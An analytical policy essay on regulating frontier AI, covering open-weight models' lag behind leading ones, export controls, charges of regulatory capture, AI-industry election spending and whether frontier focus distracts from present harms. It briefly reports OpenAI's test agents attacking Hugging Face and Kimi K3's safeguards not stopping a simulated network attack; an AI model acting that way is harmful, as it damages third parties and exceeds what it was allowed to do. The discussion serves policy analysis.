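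In July 2026, Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in tests of cyberattack capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 was also tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never achieved the most serious outcome, an attack that lets the attacker run any code they choose, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. However, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

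| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
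| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates use different tests, so the table does not establish a trend. Open models appear to be four to eight months behind, and further behind on the hardest tasks.

### Whether frontier rules are futile

If free models match those of frontier companies within a year, rules on those companies may seem pointless. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares the problem to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which has taken decades of diplomacy and inspections, and sometimes military confrontation. Even those controls were partly enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck.

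An eight-month gap is a nearly decisive argument against a policy of permanently keeping an ability from everyone else. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to test models and report the results, because officials would still get the preview that Ball described, several months before free models caught up. Some duties are also useful whatever Moonshot publishes. For example, OpenAI's own test agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and better supervision of OpenAI might have prevented that even if every Chinese model had been free.

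### Using the gap to prepare

Helen Toner, a researcher and former OpenAI board member, would use the delay more constructively, to make society more resilient. She calls the time between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", a term explained in *Helen Toner*, Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with her. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she presents this strategy as more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the abilities from spreading. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had also called for more attention to adaptation, but as a complement to controls on what models can do.

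The strategy depends on whether defenders can act within four to eight months. A bank with a large security team may find and repair many flaws in that time, but a hospital that cannot replace its old equipment for years gains much less. Even software companies have little time to spare. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

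Amateur attackers may get a new AI capability some months after organised gangs do. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters cannot run on an ordinary home computer, though a well-funded group could rent the machines to run it. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026) took AISI's results as a sign that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and freely available models was shrinking. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models compete with the freely available ones, and Epoch AI's October estimate gives his reading little support. But the gap is short even if it has stopped shrinking, and it helps only defenders who know about the new ability. If a company keeps a discovery to itself for five months, defenders may lose most of their time to prepare. The need for time to adapt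 therefore gives governments a reason to require testing and disclosure at the frontier.

### Extending the rules to open models

Another response is to apply the same duties to anyone who publishes weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes one supporter, Papadatos, who says the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Advocates of open models reply that the same models help protect people. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during an attack by OpenAI's agents.

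A small gap between open models and the frontier strengthens the case for covering open models, because a model six months behind the best may still have the capabilities that alarmed officials when they first appeared in a closed model. The main difficulty is jurisdiction, since an American law could stop Meta from publishing a model but not the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right points.

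The best time to test an open-weight model is before the company publishes the weights, when it can still respond to a bad result by keeping them private. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, and AISI and CAISI released their first results in between. MiniMax has held back M4's weights for longer. Western governments cannot compel a Chinese company to wait, but they can offer to test the model.

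### The risk to domestic companies

In July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other American companies published an open letter warning policymakers against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They argued that such restrictions would weaken competition and push more users towards Chinese AI (reported in Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*).

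This is plausible for ordinary commercial uses, where a model eight months behind may be good enough and much cheaper. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, according to Xinhua. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, though it says most of its AI work uses American models. In November, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering making such companies publish their use of Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Hindustan Times). The administration had not restricted that use.

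Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights, regardless of what American law requires. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after K3's launch because it was short of computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines.

The competitive argument is much weaker against testing closed frontier models. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, the government can have access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. A company that delayed its release by the full 30 days would lose about a quarter of a four-month lead or an eighth of an eight-month one. The tests would cause no delay if officials ran them while the company was still preparing the release.

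Some Americans want a longer lead over China before they accept any slowdown. When Qian asked people in Washington how long a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, so measuring the gap can't settle whether the lead is long enough.

### How the rules treat open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. Biden's executive order had asked for the advice. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, but wanted the government to collect more and be ready to act if the risks grew. It mainly considered marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing tools.

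In 2025, Ball similarly thought that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their marginal risks, but that this could change with the next generation. By July 2026 he was working for OpenAI and described a world dominated by open-weight models as "a dystopian hellscape", as Krywko reported.

The Trump administration has so far kept open models out of its voluntary reviews. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the new framework exempted those made by American companies. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), officials request closed American models only if their hacking abilities are state of the art, but may review open models later if their abilities jump. The measured gap makes the exemption defensible for now. But to notice such a jump, officials will need to test open models regularly, before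 the weights are public.

The EU exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, but the exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. Many of the best Chinese models have stayed below the line. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2 × 10^24, both under the EU's 10^25. Newer models may cross it. M4 uses 66 billion parameters for each token, so if MiniMax trained it on as much text as GLM-5, its compute would be about

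6 × (6.6 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

That would be enough to trigger the EU's presumption but would be only about a ninth of the American states' threshold. MiniMax might be able to rebut the presumption, since it admits that M4 is well behind the best models. If it failed and then broke the stricter rules, the Commission could restrict M4's sale in Europe but could not recall the copies.

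### China's own frontier frameworks

Chinese institutions have adopted the frontier category too. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider risks to society. Under the framework, developers should set "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" for early warning. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and closer assessment before release. Developers should not release a model that crosses a red line unless they can reduce the risk. The laboratory tested leading Chinese and foreign models that summer and found that none had crossed a red line, though some had crossed yellow lines, for instance in their ability to persuade people.

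This approach is close to the one companies accepted at the Seoul summit, and is also voluntary. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by a national industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, maintain safety teams and study the risks of frontier systems. MiniMax's decision to delay M4's weights is a precaution in keeping with such promises, but outsiders cannot yet judge how thorough the company's reviews are.

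Official Chinese guidance covers some of the same dangers. In September 2025 China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, whose listed risks include loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also discusses how open-source release can spread a model's defects and make misuse easier. The framework is guidance for companies and regulators and sets no penalties of its own.

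In October 2026, the Chinese government drafted export controls on advanced AI that would go further. Shivam (2026) reported in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the thresholds include 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models. If meeting any one threshold is enough, the controls would cover Kimi K3 and M4 because of their parameter counts alone. Foreigners could still use covered models over the internet, but a company might need a licence to send the weights abroad. The draft is more about controlling Chinese technology than public safety, but it could give Beijing the power over Moonshot's and MiniMax's releases that Western regulators lack. The consultation closed on 15 November. When MiniMax announced M4 on 3 December, it still hoped to publish the weights within weeks.

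## The charge that the category favours the leading companies

Since 2023, critics who otherwise disagree about AI have accused the leading companies of promoting frontier regulation to protect themselves from competitors. In October of that year, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation that month against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, warned in 2023 that relying on audits could entrench the large companies. Ng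 and Sacks wanted fewer rules on models, while AI Now wanted stricter rules written without the industry's help.

The effect these critics describe is usually called regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. In AI debates, most people who use the term mean what the economist George Stigler described in 1971: established companies supporting strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues also include cases where companies lobby to weaken the rules.

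Companies can capture regulators without anyone being corrupt. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know little about a technology ask for help from people who understand it, and many of the people who understand AI work for the dominant companies.

The accusation combines four claims:

- The companies shaped the term "frontier AI".
- Rules based on the term burden newcomers more than established companies.
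- The companies sought such rules for that reason.
- The label itself flatters their products.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A company might help define a category, only for the resulting law to apply just to itself and a few rivals of the same size. A legislature that no company had lobbied could still pass a licensing law that only rich firms could satisfy. Executives could hope for such a law and fail to get it. "Frontier" would be a flattering word for a product even if nobody regulated AI.

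### Who shaped the term

Company employees contributed more to *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) than their share of the author list suggests. Seven of the 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, Sara Hooker came from Cohere's research lab, and another author did the work as an OpenAI contractor. Anderljung and colleagues credit three people with setting the paper's direction as well as writing and research: Anderljung himself and two OpenAI employees, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe. Others may have given feedback or attended a workshop on a draft. But the company authors did not all hold the same views. A year later, Hooker criticised the compute thresholds that such proposals relied on.

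Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. It says it does not lobby.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out who can join. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, so a developer that considers the dangers imaginary cannot join, however good its models are. It must also publish guidelines for dealing with those risks, have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and promise to support the Forum financially for at least three years.

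Exclusion does a company little direct harm, because nobody needs the Forum's permission to sell a model. The Forum has also loosened its definition of a frontier model so that more firms can qualify. The definition now covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least a year. Most of the Forum's work is technical, on biological, nuclear and cyber risks and on the companies' safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that in March 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This gives members a modest advantage, since one might learn how to block a new attack on its models before an outsider does.

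The companies have had more influence through the practices they adopted voluntarily. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 of the interviews, the experts named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence policy. Their examples included the White House commitments of July 2023 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for matching safeguards to a model's abilities. Several experts worried that such announcements would become the starting point for regulation.

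The claim that the leading companies shaped both the category and the first duties attached to it is well supported, although they did not invent the phrase "frontier AI" and governments changed its definition several times. In California, a press release from the office of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, says that the bill "codifies" the companies' voluntary commitments.

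### What the rules cost a newcomer

The effect on newcomers depends on the type of rule. Under a licensing law, a start-up would have to finish a model and then keep paying its staff while officials decided whether to approve it, with no income from the model if the officials refused. An established company could live on income from its existing products during the wait. If officials based their standards on what the largest companies already did, the start-up would also have to build a comparable safety department before its first sale.

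One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues doubted that regulatory barriers matter much at the frontier, because they add little when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That was a reasonable view in early 2024. A year later, DeepSeek came close to the leading models with a final training run that, by its own account, cost a small fraction of that amount. A licence requirement based on a model's abilities could be a serious obstacle to an American company trying to do the same.

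No American law on frontier models has adopted licensing. SB 1047, the 2024 California bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Opponents still argued that the cost of testing and other safety measures could cripple start-ups, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The law firm O'Melveny explains that under SB 53, only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

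The argument over costs has largely lacked figures, but a simple example shows why a revenue threshold matters. Suppose that writing a framework, testing models and reporting to the state cost every company $5 million a year. That would be 10 per cent of revenue for a start-up earning $50 million, and 0.025 per cent for a company earning $20 billion. A threshold of $500 million would exempt the start-up, and no covered company would pay more than 1 per cent. If the real cost were ten times higher, a company just above the threshold would pay about 10 per cent, so the threshold protects smaller covered companies only if the duties stay fairly cheap.

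Start-ups can also suffer from rules that don't apply to them, because many build their products on models that others have published. If a law deterred Meta from releasing a new model's weights, a five-person company that relied on Meta's models would lose its cheapest source of AI. This was a serious objection to SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of enabling catastrophic harm. The objection is much weaker against a law that mainly requires large companies to publish what they do.

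The EU offers newcomers less protection because its compute threshold for systemic risk has no exemption for companies with little revenue. A young company could therefore face the full set of duties. The claim about newcomers is right about licensing, partly right about the EU, and mostly wrong about California's law.

### What the companies lobbied for

The best evidence that companies wanted rules to keep rivals out is Sam Altman's public request to Congress in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models. His company, OpenAI, was then the market leader. But OpenAI also wanted to exempt smaller projects, and it did not campaign for licences when California considered regulating AI.

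Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found in 2024 that no big technology company had publicly supported SB 1047. Google opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, Meta had "concerns", and IBM opposed it outright. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose it too. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons because they were matters of national security, while states could deal with problems such as biased hiring and deepfakes. OpenAI thus treated the special dangers of frontier models as a reason for California not to regulate them, at a time when no federal law did so.

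The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks* reports that Anthropic considered SB 1047 too prescriptive in places but concluded that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice, which led to SB 53.

The two companies differed again in 2025. In August OpenAI (2025) asked California not to duplicate the EU's Code of Practice, which the company had just said it would sign, or federal tests it had agreed to undergo. It proposed that the state presume a company compliant if it had signed the European code, PYMNTS reported. This would have saved OpenAI from doing similar work twice, but would not have helped an American firm with no reason to sign the code.

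On 8 September Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, although it would have preferred a federal law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, liked the bill's distinction between large and small companies. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he said that Anthropic wanted to avoid holding back competitors, or even being accused of it.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring during training and better cybersecurity, according to the blogger Goryachev.

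Most of the largest companies resisted the first serious attempt to pass frontier rules, a California bill, though they should have welcomed it if such rules were mainly a barrier to newcomers. Ball notes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and have more often exploited existing ones. A company could still oppose a state bill while hoping for a federal licence, so resistance in California doesn't rule out a desire to keep out competitors. But Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, the reverse of what one would expect if they secretly wanted strict rules.

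Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that companies were trying to build barriers to competitors. One reasoned that AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason has weakened, because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public in 2026. The other interviewees worried more that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, though most did not think that industry had already captured American policy.

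Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found a similar pattern in the press. They examined 100 articles about the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and identified 249 cases of what they call corporate capture. The most common type was the spread of narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation". The count suggests that companies more often argued for less regulation than for rules that would hamper smaller rivals, though press reports cannot show how often lobbying succeeded or what companies did in private.

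Anthropic is harder to judge, because it has supported stricter rules that would apply to itself. One of the experts told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want its existing practices written into law, since it would pay little to comply while competitors had to catch up. Anthropic could benefit in this way, but SB 53's main duties apply to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, so any advantage would be over rivals of similar or greater size. Amodei may also believe what he says about the dangers, and public statements alone are not enough to distinguish that belief from a commercial motive.

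### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

People connected with the leading companies funded both sides of the political fight over AI, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national framework. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s* reports that Leading the Future's affiliated non-profit urged Congress to adopt a White House plan for preemption, which would let federal law override state AI laws. Public First, founded some months later, favours stronger safeguards.

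The table draws mainly on NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic; Amodei; other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
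| Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Supported candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Other counts are lower. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that put all AI super PACs' spending on congressional races at $79 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic both described themselves as independent of the two networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), although OpenAI's policy chief reportedly helped to conceive Leading the Future. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's non-profit arm raised. Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go towards elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).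 The gift could still help campaigns, because covering a group's other expenses can free other donors' money for them.

Meta separately announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another that would work in several states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reported that the multistate super PAC aimed in part to counter state regulation of AI.

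The most expensive contest directly concerned a frontier law. Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, his state's law on frontier models, sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that voters opposed such laws. After the race, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November with help from Public First.

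Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the spending shows that the leading companies and their backers have no common position on frontier rules. The president of one leading company helped pay for the campaign against Bores, while a group funded largely by another company tried to get him elected.

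### The accusers' own interests

Those who accuse companies of capture often have money at stake too. When LeCun criticised his rivals in 2023, his employer was giving away the weights of its models, and limits on doing so would have hurt it. Ng ran a fund that started AI companies, and Sacks was a venture capitalist. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations that seem to serve the accuser's interests, including statements by LeCun and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* names this tactic, in which an industry complains of capture so that it can avoid regulation.

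Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator described SB 1047 as a scheme by market leaders to keep out small companies. Transformer pointed out that both owned stakes in OpenAI. They therefore stood to gain if OpenAI faced fewer competitors, but they had also invested in many start-ups and would have lost money if the bill had hurt those companies. Their opposition is some evidence that they expected the bill to hurt their investments overall, but it doesn't show whether the bill would have harmed the public.

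Newcomers lobby for favourable rules as well. Wei and colleagues describe the case of Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded Mistral and then pressed for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. Such interests do not make the accusers wrong. Ng's investments, for example, do not affect whether his warning about open-source developers is true.

### A flattering label

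A company that calls its model "frontier" is telling customers that the model is among the best available. Warning that the same model might help to design a weapon can also suggest this, because only a very capable system could be so dangerous. The label may also raise a company's standing with politicians. In seven of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, the experts mentioned social or intellectual status as a source of influence, and one described officials who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". An executive whom the government calls a frontier developer has an advantage with such officials over one who makes software for benefits offices.

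But the label now has disadvantages for companies. A company whose model crosses the EU's threshold can escape the stricter duties only by arguing that its model is clearly worse than the best, which it would probably not want to tell customers. In California, large frontier developers must make public promises that officials can enforce. The claim that the label makes companies look good is plausible but hard to measure, because showing its commercial value would take studies of customers or investors.

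The evidence that companies shaped the category is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they did so to keep newcomers out. A federal licensing law without an exemption for small firms would be a clearer test of their motives, because companies that supported it could not point to such an exemption, as Amodei did when he praised SB 53.

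## The charge that the category draws attention away from systems already in use

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They thought the summit paid too much attention to the "remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems, when employers were already firing people by algorithm, lenders were profiling applicants by postcode, and police forces were using discredited software to predict crime.

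This charge doesn't depend on the companies' motives. Even if no company had helped to define frontier AI, the category could still lead governments to neglect other problems. The argument runs as follows:

- Politicians and officials have limited time, money and attention.
- The category "frontier AI" directs these towards severe and speculative harms.
- Systems already in use in hiring, policing, welfare and consumer products therefore get less attention than they otherwise would.

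The charge assumes that systems already in use would otherwise get more attention. Hiring tools, for example, may get less attention than they deserve because few politicians have taken an interest in them. To show that frontier AI is a distraction, critics need evidence that governments would have done more about such tools if nobody had talked about frontier models.

The letter also criticised the choice of participants, saying that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while a few companies sought to shape the rules. A longer agenda would not have solved that problem if the same people had written it. The signatories also argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", so they did not think that the two always compete.

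### Objections to the focus and to the word

Jack Stilgoe made a similar criticism in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* (2023), before the government chose frontier AI as the summit's subject. He welcomed the plan for a summit but called science-fiction scenarios a "useful displacement activity" that let people avoid present dangers. He compared the debate to a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where geneticists agreed on guidelines for their own research. Senator Ted Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. Stilgoe wanted governments to ask the public what it cared about, or they might end up "governing an imaginary technology rather than a real one".

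His article doesn't mention "frontier AI". The worry about distraction is older than the policy category, so the category can at most have made an existing problem worse.

Others objected to the word "frontier" itself. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, urged people to reject the term "frontier AI", partly because of its colonial imagery. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) similarly argued that the idea of land "up for grabs" made imperialism and exploitation seem permissible in American history. On this view, the word encourages companies to treat data, creative work and markets as unclaimed territory, although other people already have a stake in them.

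The colonial imagery of "frontier" is a good reason to dislike the word, but it is weak evidence that the category distracts from systems already in use. A legislature could keep the word and regulate both frontier models and welfare algorithms, or it could rename frontier models "very large models" and still ignore welfare algorithms.

In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (2025), Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America proposed naming systems by what they do. They listed things that people call "AI", including ChatGPT, software that scans CVs, an insurer's algorithm for deciding on health coverage, facial recognition, rent-setting software and Google Maps. They argued that when lawmakers put all of these under one name, every bill looks like a vote on technological progress. A legislator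 who wants to stop a biased benefits system then has to answer the objection that regulation might prevent a cure for cancer.

They suggested laws that each deal with a particular harm. One would make it a crime to create or distribute sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Another would require developers to test decision systems for accuracy and bias before selling them, and a third would ban chatbots from providing therapy.

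Williams and Winters were criticizing the word "AI", and "frontier model" is at least more precise. It may even help their cause, because a bill on hiring software can't easily be mistaken for a bill on frontier models. But a legislator still can't tell from the term what harm the law is meant to prevent, and they wanted that to be clear from the start.

The word "speculative" in the charge is also less accurate than it was. It fairly described most frontier risks in October 2023 and still applies to human extinction, but it no longer applies to hacking, since OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Some dangers always counted as both frontier and near-term risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from immediate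 issues. Cyberattacks were on the Lords' list of near-term risks and were also one of the main subjects at Bletchley.

### Whether talk of extinction changes what people worry about

The best experimental evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

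The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

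If the distraction hypothesis held for individuals, people who read about extinction would have worried less about immediate harms. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of those harms. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

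| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

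Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the hypothesis predicts. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed statistical significance. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment. The only clear result came from the first experiment, where the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harms.

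The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But every group in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The results are mixed, and the article's title slightly overstates them, but they give very little support to the distraction hypothesis as it applies to the public.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reached a compatible conclusion. It argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who fear extinction therefore have a practical reason to also talk about present harms.

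The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This overstates the result, because a participant can rate every harm ten out of ten, while a parliamentary committee with time for six hearings must choose how to divide them between subjects. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

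The participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines once, whereas an official may spend three years in a unit devoted to frontier models. The headlines were about existential threats, so the study did not test the effect of the term "frontier AI", which many people use when discussing dangers well short of extinction.

### Money and legislative time

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues looked for effects beyond public opinion. As they reconstruct the critics' case, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives a dominant role in policy debates, and leads companies to steer discussion towards the future and political leaders to write laws for future systems.

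The researchers doubted that warnings of extinction had driven investment. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. They pointed out that academics, politicians and others had signed the extinction statement of May 2023 alongside executives. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, so he is not a neutral judge of this debate. Still, their demand for evidence of cause and effect is reasonable.

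British spending gives the critics some support. In June 2023 the government announced £31 million over five years for research on responsible AI, according to Stilgoe, who helped to lead the programme. That is less than a third of the Frontier AI Taskforce's £100 million, though the comparison is rough because ministers first intended that money for infrastructure and public services. If critics can show that renaming the taskforce moved money from hospitals to testing frontier models, that would be a case of displacement, though the hospitals would have lost help with adopting AI rather than protection from it.

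Britain has also loosened its rules on some deployed systems. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make more decisions about people without human involvement. But ministers had proposed a similar change in a July 2022 bill, more than a year before they adopted the term "frontier AI", so the category can hardly have caused it.

In the United States, legislatures that passed frontier laws were also regulating how AI is used. Maldonado lists Colorado's statute on automated decision-making, Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act and California's rules on automated decisions. The table lists some of these laws alongside the frontier laws.

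| State | Law on frontier models | Laws on uses |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, signed September 2025 | Privacy rules on automated decisions, final in September 2025; companion-chatbot law, October 2025 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Ban on discriminatory use of AI in employment, passed in 2024 |
| New York | RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Companion-chatbot law, in force since November 2025 |
| Colorado | None | Law on high-risk decision systems, first passed in 2024 |

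Illinois had already dealt with discrimination by hiring software when it turned to frontier models. Colorado has had more trouble addressing such discrimination, and lawmakers there postponed their 2024 law before it took effect, after businesses complained about the burden. A frontier law can't have drawn attention away from it, because Colorado has none. Resistance from the companies that would have to comply better explains the delay.

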